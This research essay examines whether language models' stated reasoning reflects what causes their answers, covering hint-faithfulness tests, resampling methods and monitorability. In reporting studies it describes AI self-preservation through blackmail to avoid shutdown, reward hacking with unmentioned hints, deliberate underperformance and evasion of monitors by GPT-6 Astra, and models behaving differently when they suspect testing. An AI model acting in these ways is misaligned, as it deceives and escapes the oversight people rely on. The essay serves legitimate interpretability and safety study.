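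In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to select one of ten numbers or things and then answer questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which item it had selected. The reported item changed at least once in 94% to 100% of dialogues, depending on the model and game, even though the researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it. They concluded that the models' hidden goals drift.

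Shkolnikov objects that the models may never have made a hidden choice that could drift. After the instruction to choose secretly and the reply "DONE", every run contains the same text. Apart from rounding differences, the internal state is also the same, so different runs can't contain different secret numbers. When later asked what they had chosen, Gemma and Qwen spread their answers over the ten options. When the prompt stated the secret choice, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. These are only two models of moderate size, but the argument about identical text applies to any model whose internal state is determined by the text.

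Repeated samples from identical text can still lean toward the same answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and found a pattern for soccer in its activations just before it named soccer. When they replaced that pattern with another, the model answered "Rugby". This shows that the answer depended on something inside the network, but not that the model had picked a sport several turns earlier and kept it in mind.

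### When the model can write its choice down

Shanahan and colleagues note in passing that a model could overcome the problem by writing down its object in a monologue hidden from the user. The object would then be part of the text the model processes on later turns.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model hosting the game can't reliably keep a secret word if it sees only the public conversation and the word varies between games with the same public text. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e", both "game" and "lake" are still possible, and the player guesses K. The host must fill in a letter if the word is "lake" but not if it is "game". The model's input is the same in both cases, so its reply has the same probabilities and can't be reliably right for both words. The argument doesn't apply to a model that uses the same word in every game, because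 it could work out the word afresh on each turn.

The researchers tested four open-weight models by copying each game after four turns. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked it to confirm or deny candidates that fitted the board. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it had revealed and deny all the others. The models passed in 2% to 12% of games when they could see only the public conversation, and in 82% to 98% when the researchers kept their hidden reasoning from turn to turn. Keeping the reasoning helped less in a second task, where the model played a patient with a secret illness. One model's pass rate rose only from 12% to 16%.

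A model that reasons in writing can also give consistent answers without having made an early choice. In another test by Huang and colleagues, a model had to think of four numbers and follow instructions to copy, shuffle and discard them. The routine guarantees that the last number left matches one set aside earlier. DeepSeek-V3 named matching numbers in 4 of 150 trials, and in 48 when prompted to reason in writing. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, succeeded in all 150. But R1 could have first chosen the four numbers in its reasoning after the final question, then applied the instructions to them.

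Baldelli and colleagues point out that chat interfaces normally discard a model's hidden reasoning between turns. If a user asks the dinner assistant on the next turn why it suggested soup, its input may no longer include the reasoning that preceded the suggestion. The assistant then has only the visible conversation as evidence, which is roughly what the user has.

Unlike a secret number, a learned goal is built into the weights by training, and the weights are the same in every run. The goal should therefore influence many runs in the same direction, while a plan the model happened to write down in one conversation may not recur in the next. Repeating the run is a way to distinguish a learned goal from such a plan.

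### What a count of runs can establish

Suppose a researcher runs a prompt once and the model writes that it wants to please its grader. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of such statements runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower limit is 2.5% because at any lower rate, a single run would contain the statement less than 2.5% of the time, which is below the conventional cut-off on each side of a 95% interval.

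| Runs | Runs with the statement | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 100 | 30 | 21% to 40% |

A model can have a behaviour that doesn't appear in a sample of its runs. If a behaviour never appears in 100 runs, its rate could still be close to 3%, because a behaviour with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of never appearing in 100 runs. A researcher who tries only ten runs has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing a behaviour with a rate of 5%.

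These figures assume independent runs with the same prompt and settings. Runs that branch from a shared beginning aren't independent. Luo and colleagues, for instance, grew their dialogues as a tree in which several branches continue the same earlier turns, so a hundred of those branches provide less information than a hundred separate dialogues would. Runs with one prompt, however many there are, show only how often the behaviour follows that prompt, and other prompts may produce it at quite different rates.

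Developers need to know about behaviour across many prompts, including some they haven't tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability that a response would show an unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling the prompt repeatedly, or by computing the probability of a specific text directly. If n prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each receives one response, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

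1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of 10,000 prompts has a 0.01% chance of producing a behavior, the chance that at least one does is 63%. In practice a few prompts often account for much of the risk, so the method focuses on the ten highest probabilities in the test set. It transforms each probability p to −log(−log p), fits a straight line to these values against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extends the line to larger numbers of prompts.

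The researchers used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability they would find among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 34% were too low. Such forecasts are useful for noticing a danger early but too rough to certify that a model is safe. They also depend heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test set, and they assume users will send the same kind of prompts.

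The same approach could estimate how often a model would output a claim that it has a particular goal. Calculating the probability of one exact sentence takes little compute, but that probability alone would be too low because the same claim can be worded in many ways.

### Transcripts chosen because they are striking

People tend to publish unusual transcripts. The more runs they search, the more likely they are to find something remarkable, even if the model almost never does it.

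Shkolnikov describes a program that flips two coins. One decides whether it writes that it will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it writes that it will admit doing so. A quarter of the time, it writes that it will trade and won't admit it. A reader who saw only that output would naturally think the program was trying to hide the trade. Seeing all the outputs would correct this impression, because the program writes that it won't admit trading just as often when it writes that it won't trade.

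Comparing many cases can reveal a real connection between a model's situation and its answers. Shkolnikov had Gemma and Qwen play a trading system that had used a secret tip and had to report to its manager. The models favoured concealing the tip more strongly when the manager didn't already know about it, by an average of 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The differences were 59 and 25 points when the question was phrased positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively. A single transcript would have shown neither the effect of the manager's knowledge nor how much that effect depended on the question's wording.

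One genuine transcript proves that a behaviour can happen, and if the behaviour is dangerous enough, a developer may not need to know more before acting. To estimate how common the behaviour is, readers need to know how many runs the publisher searched. If the transcript was the only case in 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is roughly 0.003% to 0.6%.

### How far a sentence should shift the odds

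Suppose models with a certain hidden goal write a particular sentence in 30% of runs, and models without the goal write it in 10%. If a researcher sees the sentence in a single run, the odds that the model has the goal triple, because a model with the goal is three times as likely to write it. Odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% probability) would become 3 to 9 (25%).

Now suppose the researcher makes ten runs and sees the sentence in three. Each sighting multiplies the odds by 3, but each of the other seven runs multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, because the sentence is more often absent when there is no goal. The combined factor is

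3³ × (0.7/0.9)⁷ ≈ 4.6,

which raises the probability from 10% to about 34%. One sighting in ten runs would give a factor of 3 × (0.7/0.9)⁹, or about 0.31, so it counts against the goal. Someone who saw only the transcript with the sentence would triple the odds when the full set of runs called for cutting them by more than two-thirds.

A reader who knows how the publisher selected the transcript can account for the selection. Suppose the publisher makes ten runs and posts one that contains the sentence, if any do. Such a post would appear 97% of the time for a model with the goal and 65% of the time for one without it, so seeing the post multiplies the odds that the model has the goal by only 1.5. With 50 runs, the publisher would almost always find an example whether or not the model had the goal, and the reader would learn practically nothing from the post.

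More runs reduce the sampling error, but they don't show whether models with the goal really write the sentence 30% of the time and models without it 10%. If those rates are right and the sentence appears in 30 of 100 runs, the odds that the model has the goal increase by a factor of about 4.7 million. If models without the goal instead write the sentence 25% of the time, perhaps because the prompt makes it likely, the same runs increase the odds by a factor of only 1.9. To measure that rate, researchers need comparison models that are known to lack the goal but otherwise behave much like the one under study.

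## Whether stated reasoning reports what caused the answer

A model might give the same reason in all 100 runs even if that reason did not affect its answer. Suppose the dinner assistant always writes that the user sounds tired before it suggests pasta. A researcher could change this text to say that the user sounds energetic and see whether the assistant still suggests pasta. She could also look for a cause that the text leaves out, such as the user's praise for last night's pasta.

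These checks correspond to two of Barez and colleagues' conditions for faithfulness: the stated steps must affect the answer, and the account must not omit a decisive cause. Reasoning can meet one condition and fail the other. The remark about tiredness might lead the assistant to choose a quick dish, even though it made the remark only because the earlier praise had already inclined it towards pasta. Or the assistant might list every cause correctly, yet suggest the same dish if it wrote no reasoning.

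### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning of a model with 175 billion weights in several ways, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer at every cut. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the later sentences probably didn't determine it. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

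They also inserted errors into the model's reasoning, and in one example the model clearly used the altered text. The problem stated that 30% of an invented people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population has at least four. The researchers changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was slightly nearer.

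Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording of the reasoning carries information that a human reader would miss. Another model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question, and accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against such hidden information. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over having no reasoning, so the extra computing time alone couldn't explain why reasoning helped.

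If editing the stated reasoning changes the answer, the model used that text, but the text may still omit something important. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have either ignored the text or corrected the error in it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to observe the model's real reasoning, and note that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful.

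Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turn such edits into scores. If p is the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, and q is the probability of the same answer when a prompt tells the model not to reason, then their necessity score is

(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q).

The score is 0 when p and q are equal and approaches 1 as q approaches 0. If removing the reasoning lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.91. But a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 still scores 0.83, even though the model would give the same answer nine times out of ten without the reasoning. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning made much practical difference.

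Two companion scores measure the effect of paraphrasing the reasoning and of replacing it with reasoning about an unrelated task. Liu and colleagues tested all three scores on models they had trained to have particular faults. One model, for example, learned to write out a derivation even though the prompt already contained the answer. The scores distinguished these faults, but faults that arise in ordinary training may be less clear-cut.

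### Planting a cause

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations would mention a planted cause. They put solved examples in the prompt before the question, with the correct option always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position for the new question even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that, because the position changed the answer anyway, the answer can't depend only on what the model wrote.

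Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied this method to two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added hints to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. The six kinds of hint, which *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) later reused, were a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a visual pattern, a label in the question's metadata, information about the grader, and information that the model shouldn't have. A response counts only if the hint changed the answer, because otherwise there is no influence to report.

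According to Young, Claude acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. RL that rewarded only the outcome made the reasoning modestly more faithful, but the improvement levelled off.

Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey and colleagues in which researchers could see what a model's written reasoning left out. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, which led to 4. Analysis of the network showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because 4 divided by 5 is 0.8.

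Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, where RL teaches a model to get a high score by using a hint instead of solving the problem. Young reports that even when RL increased the use of hints, models mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. Someone trying to infer the reward function from the models' reasoning would usually see an attempt to solve the problem and conclude that training had rewarded good solutions, when it had taught the models to use hints.

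Suppose a model exploits a hint in every run but mentions it in only 2% of them, and models that don't exploit hints never claim to. A single mention would be strong evidence of exploitation, but a transcript without one lowers the odds of exploitation by only 2%. Even after reading 50 independent transcripts, an investigator would have only a 64% chance of finding at least one mention.

How often a model mentions a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The model may have more to discuss when a harmful hint contradicts its own working than when a helpful hint agrees with it. A low rate of mentions for one kind of hint therefore doesn't show that the same model rarely mentions other influences.

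Hint tests can also make reasoning look less faithful than it is, because some answers switch to the hinted option through random sampling. If 20 answers switch and 5 of them mention the hint, the measured rate is 25%. But if 5 of the other 15 would have switched without the hint, it influenced only 15 answers, and the model mentioned it in a third of those. Researchers can reduce this error by repeating the question many times with and without the hint.

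The tests have also become harder to run on newer models. The forum post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes an Anthropic system card, a document that accompanies a model's release, as reporting that Claude Opus 4 used clues in the prompt much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. This made the existing tests less informative, because a model that ignores a clue, such as a professor's opinion, hasn't shown that it would report one it did use. The post's title nonetheless claims that the tests still mostly work.

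### Deciding what counts as a mention

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families on 498 questions, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. These models generally acknowledged hints more often than the two that Chen and colleagues tested, but some of the difference may come from how each study identified acknowledgments.

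Suppose a model writes "The professor thinks it's B. Let me work it out," and then derives B. A search for the word "professor" counts this as a mention, but a stricter judge might not, because the model hasn't acknowledged that the professor's opinion affected its answer. Young reports that three classification methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints about a professor's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

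*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a later analysis of nearly the same data, shows how much this can matter. Young searched for keywords separately in the reasoning, which developers often call thinking text, and in the answer that a user would see.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of 10,506 influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
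| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For the professor hints, the keywords were missing from both texts in only 2.4% of cases, which makes this the most openly mentioned kind of hint. But when another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the acknowledgment rate was only 53.9%, one of the lowest. Both measurements could be right, because models may often mention the professor without stating that the opinion influenced their answers. Anyone quoting either number as "the faithfulness rate" needs to say what it measures. Young notes that the choice of classifier can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

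The table also shows that the final answer is a much poorer source than the thinking text. In an extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had keywords in its thinking text in 93% of 819 influenced cases and never in its answers. Qwen3.5-27B repeated keywords in its answers much more often, and only 19.6% of its cases had them in the thinking text alone.

*Lie to Me* suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence internally and suppress it in their answers, but a keyword count can't establish that. An answer to a multiple-choice question is normally a short summary, so a model could leave out the professor for brevity, just as it leaves out its arithmetic. In the later paper, Young proposes that the gap is a by-product of training rather than intentional deception. Whatever the explanation, a user who sees only the answer will miss most mentions of the hint.

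### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

A chain of thought can also misrepresent how sure the model is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from many points in their reasoning. A probe used the model's activations up to that point. A prompt forced the model to answer immediately. A second language model, acting as a monitor, read the text so far and either named the answer the first model had settled on or replied that it couldn't tell.

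On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA questions, all three began near chance and generally improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast between benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

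In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Another question asked what a line of Python code would print. The probe first predicted the answer that was right for Python 2. When the model wrote about how Python 3 differs, the probe's prediction changed at around the same point as the text.

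Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning performative, but their result doesn't require the model to be writing for an audience. Training that rewards correct answers does little to discourage a model from writing more once it has one, and they suggest that this kind of reward encourages relevant text more than concise text. Style may also explain part of the gap. People often present the evidence before the conclusion, even when they decided on the conclusion first, so a monitor reading their essays would also identify the conclusion later than they reached it.

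Changes of mind in the text seem to be more informative. In responses where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur almost exclusively where the probe shows large shifts, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. The researchers also found that the text sometimes changed before the activations did and sometimes after, depending on the model, the questions and the analysis settings.

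Boppana and colleagues extend the probe predictions of Cox and colleagues to much larger reasoning models. A probe alone doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, but the forced answers show that the model could already produce its final answer at that point. A reader of the "New World Order" transcript would still have wrongly inferred that the model was unsure.

### When the task requires written reasoning

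The contrast between easy and hard questions suggests that reasoning matters more when a model can't answer without it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by inserting an error into one step of a correct solution, deleting everything after it and having the model continue. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer, explicitly correct it, or continue as if the error weren't there. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model.

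| Questions | Accuracy without inserted errors | Continuations with a wrong answer after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the errors in the mathematics problems were wrong numbers or operations, while the others were misleading sentences. When Jia and Mu used the same numerical errors on a harder arithmetic task, 64.5% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. Misleading sentences led to wrong answers only about a fifth of the time on similar tasks, so the kind of error evidently matters too. Still, when the type of error was the same, the model depended more on its text in harder tasks.

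Here again, some of the labels depend on the judge. Changing the judge's instructions moved the share of recoveries classed as ignoring the error, rather than correcting it, from 4% to 89%. The rate of wrong answers didn't change, because it can be checked against the answer key, so it is a better basis for conclusions than any rate that depends on whether a phrase sounds like a correction.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) argues that such dependence makes reasoning useful for monitoring even if it isn't fully faithful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. It suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses as a tool, rather than as a story about its reasoning. An accountant's scratch paper may not show why she took the job, but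 she would find it hard to do a long calculation without writing down the intermediate figures.

METR gave models questions that they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) similarly concluded that a chain of thought is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task, as summarised in the post *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025).

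These results fit with the low rates of mention in the hint experiments. A model can copy "the answer is C" without writing out any reasoning, so its text may show no sign of the clue. If the clue is a set of instructions for computing the answer, and the model can't follow them without writing out steps, parts of the computation have to appear in the text. So if a readable chain of thought shows no sign of a complicated clue, the model probably didn't use it, but we can't conclude the same about a simple clue.

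The argument also applies only to reasoning the task requires. Suppose the dinner assistant has learned to prefer recipes with few ingredients and has to count them in writing. A reader would see the counts and could work out what it was minimising. But the assistant can count them without mentioning that hurried raters had preferred short lists, or saying whether it wants to please the user or satisfy a grader. The required steps show the method, but they don't have to show the training reward or the learned goal unless the model must reason about those to do the task.

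Even when a chain of thought affects the answer, readers can't easily tell which steps influenced it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar sentences in one solution to a geometry problem, each a proposal to look for a mistake. One had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone identified the important ones better than a simple baseline, but far from reliably.

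Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that probes could generally predict answers to the same MMLU questions earlier in larger models than in smaller ones. Lanham and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023. On seven of eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion did. A developer therefore has to check which tasks each new model can do without written reasoning.

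### How training separates text from causes

A model's stated reasoning can stop reflecting what caused its answer even if nobody rewards the model for hiding anything, because RL can reinforce any sentences that happened to accompany a good score.

Suppose the dinner assistant mentions the user's tiredness in half of its runs early in training. Those runs score well 70% of the time, because the assistant tends to follow the remark with a simple dish, and the other runs score well 40% of the time. If training made the assistant imitate its high-scoring runs, the remark would appear in 64% of runs after one round. Now suppose the assistant learns to pick simple dishes whatever it writes first. All of its runs then score well with or without the remark, so training no longer changes how often the remark appears, and it stays at 64%. A reader would take the remark for the reason behind the dish.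 Some researchers call this vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function.

This example assumes that the reward doesn't penalize extra text. A length penalty would push the assistant to drop the useless remark, but it could also encourage compressed reasoning that is harder for people to follow.

Text can be useful to a model without being a valid argument, as an experiment with small models shows. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million weights on only correct solutions to artificial school mathematics problems, for which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of these invalid solutions had correct grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, so a reader who checked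 only the arithmetic wouldn't have noticed the error.

Another model was trained on solutions with a tenth of their tokens shuffled. On problems with 20 operations, when the training problems had at most 15, it answered 83.9% correctly, against 83.3% for the model trained on intact solutions. None of its written solutions passed the checker. A model trained on solutions to entirely different problems did much worse. It answered 82% of problems of familiar lengths correctly, but mostly the short ones, and its accuracy fell to about 20% at 15 operations.

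Puduppully and colleagues caution that invalid text doesn't mean that no useful reasoning occurred inside the network. Their models were also tiny and learned by imitating solutions rather than through RL. But the results are a problem for the argument that if a chain of thought helps a model, it must describe how the model got its answer. The necessity argument is safer when it relies on specific information that the task requires, such as the contents of a clue, than on the text looking like a proof.

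If a reward also penalises incriminating statements in the reasoning, training can remove those statements while the behaviour continues.

### The reported decline in GPT-6 Astra

Stated reasoning may be becoming less useful in the newest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, uses "monitorability" to mean the extent to which a chain of thought contains incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour. This is narrower than faithfulness, because a chain of thought could expose a theft without giving the real reason for it.

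OpenAI found that Astra could better control what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI says the evasion findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade, and that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

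The decline also appears outside tests of deliberate evasion. The system card reports decreases on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths. Comparing the models at similar lengths matters because a model that wrote less would have fewer chances to reveal anything.

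OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and takes this as a sign that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The necessity argument would predict this limit. The limit is less reassuring for a model that can do more without writing out its reasoning, because more tasks then need little reasoning. A clean chain of thought is weaker evidence of good behaviour with Astra than with Sol, even if Astra misbehaves less often. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond examining the chain of thought.

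## Resampling to test whether a stated reason matters

A researcher can test whether the dinner assistant's remark that the user sounds tired affects its suggestion by restarting the run just before the remark, letting the assistant write something else, and seeing what it suggests. The suggestion varies from run to run even when the remark stays the same, so she needs many runs with the remark and many without it.

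### The procedure

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, describe a way to do this for any sentence in a chain of thought:

1. Keep the prompt and everything the model wrote before the sentence.
2. Add the sentence, have the model continue to a final answer 100 times, and record the answers.
3. Take the sentence away and have the model write its own next sentence and continue, again 100 times.
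4. From the runs in step 3, discard those whose new sentence means much the same as the old one.
5. Compare the two sets of answers.

For step 4, a separate network turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers calculate the cosine similarity between the new sentence's list and the original's, which is higher the more closely the two lists point in the same direction. They count the new sentence as different if this similarity is below the median for all pairs of sentences in their data.

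The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers:

importance = KL( p(answer | a different sentence) ‖ p(answer | the original sentence) ).

Lanham and colleagues had instead cut the reasoning off and demanded an answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues show that this can miss a sentence's effect. In their example, a version of Qwen with 14 billion weights, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. The thirteenth sentence of its reasoning proposed converting the number to decimal, and from there its chance of finishing with 19 rose sharply. Demanding an answer right after that sentence doesn't reveal the change, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

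Across 20 solutions to ten hard math problems, forcing the model to answer made calculations look most important. Resampling gave more weight to sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. Once the model has chosen a plan, the calculations often follow whether or not a particular sentence introduces them.

### When a removed idea comes back

After a sentence is removed from its reasoning, a model may write the same thing a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures that account for this.

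The resilience score counts how many times a researcher has to remove an idea before it stays away. A program removes the sentence that states the idea and has the model continue from that point. It then searches the new text for the sentence most similar to the one it removed. If the similarity is above a threshold, the program removes that sentence too, restarts from there, and adds one to the score. Otherwise, it stops.

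The stricter importance measure, which they call counterfactual++, uses only continuations in which nothing similar to the original sentence appears anywhere:

importance++ = KL( p(answer | the idea never appears) ‖ p(answer | the original sentence) ).

Invented results for the dinner assistant show how much the choice of measure matters. With the remark about tiredness, the assistant suggests pasta in 80 of 100 continuations. Without the remark, the 100 continuations divide as follows.

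| What the assistant writes instead | Continuations | Suggest pasta |
|---|---|---|
| The same remark in other words | 50 | 40 |
| Something different, but it mentions tiredness later | 30 | 24 |
| Nothing about tiredness at any point | 20 | 8 |

Counting all 100, the assistant suggests pasta 72% of the time, and the KL divergence from the original 80% is

0.72 · log(0.72/0.80) + 0.28 · log(0.28/0.20) ≈ 0.018.

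Dropping the first row leaves 32 pasta suggestions in 50, or 64%, and an importance of 0.069. Keeping only the last row gives 40% and an importance++ of 0.38, about twenty times the first figure.

The last figure rests on only 20 continuations. It may also be confounded, because the researcher selected runs in which the assistant happened not to mention tiredness, rather than preventing it from doing so. In some of those runs, the assistant may have already turned to a curry for a dinner party and had no reason to discuss how the user felt. The dinner party would then account for part of the difference.

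### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario that Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had designed to study harmful behaviour by AI agents. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. The emails reveal that the firm will wipe Alex at 5 p.m., seven minutes after the session starts, that only the chief technology officer can stop this, and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the wipe. Their reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

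The researchers used four open-weight reasoning models at a temperature of 0.7. For each model, they collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail, then generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Language models sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled the sentences by function.

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after roughly one to four rounds. Their importance++ was about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes and blackmail otherwise happened half the time, 0.002 would correspond to a change of about three percentage points. Sampling noise alone produces values above zero, so figures this small are hard to distinguish from no effect. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail.

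Sentences that made a plan had higher scores, but this is limited evidence about the model's reasons. One of the paper's examples of a plan is to email the officer and threaten to expose his affair. A run without any sentence like that will usually be a run without blackmail, whatever the model's reasons. The low score for self-preservation can't be explained this way. The labelling rules favoured a higher score, since a plan that emphasised survival counted as self-preservation. However, the categories differed only on the stricter measure, and all scored about the same on the ordinary one.

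The result is good evidence that the models didn't need to write about survival to decide on blackmail, but much weaker evidence that they had no tendency to avoid shutdown. Every continuation, with or without the sentence, followed the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation implied for Alex's ability to keep pursuing its goals. A model might blackmail because training gave it a tendency to resist shutdown, or because it is continuing the thriller that the emails set up. In either case, if the model gets from the emails to the threat without relying on the sentence "My primary goal is survival", deleting that sentence won't change what it does.

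Macar and colleagues say this null finding isn't definitive, but they consider it suggestive because complex tasks often require a model to write out its reasoning, including its goals. That may be true of a plan with several steps, but a threat of deletion may influence a model without the model writing anything down.

Research on models that suspect they are being tested gives a clearer example of an unwritten influence. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Schoen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety tests without writing that they might be in one. Evidence is mixed on whether writing down the suspicion changes behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that doing so had little causal effect on benchmark behaviour in open-weight reasoning models, while Aranguri and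 Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, refuse more requests on one benchmark.

A reason that matters can also seem not to if the text contains a substitute for it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that the researchers learned little from removing or altering a single important step, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. Macar and colleagues' stricter measure accounts for repetition of the same idea, but not for a different idea that leads to the same conclusion. If the assistant can justify suggesting pasta by either tiredness or a nearly empty fridge, removing one reason may leave the suggestion unchanged.

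### Handwritten sentences and the model's own

Resampling replaces a sentence with one the model produces at that point in the text, which researchers call an on-policy change. An off-policy change inserts text the model would be unlikely to write there. Macar and colleagues compared the two by trying to talk models out of blackmail, and out of exposing the officer's private life to others, which they call whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that, for example, expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or proposed a pause. For the off-policy version, they wrote some sentences themselves and took others from different models or from other runs of the same model. For the on-policy version, they sampled many next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

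The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the final outcome. The model's own sentences had much larger effects and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. The researchers also examined the text immediately around each insertion to see whether the model ignored the sentence or changed its plan.

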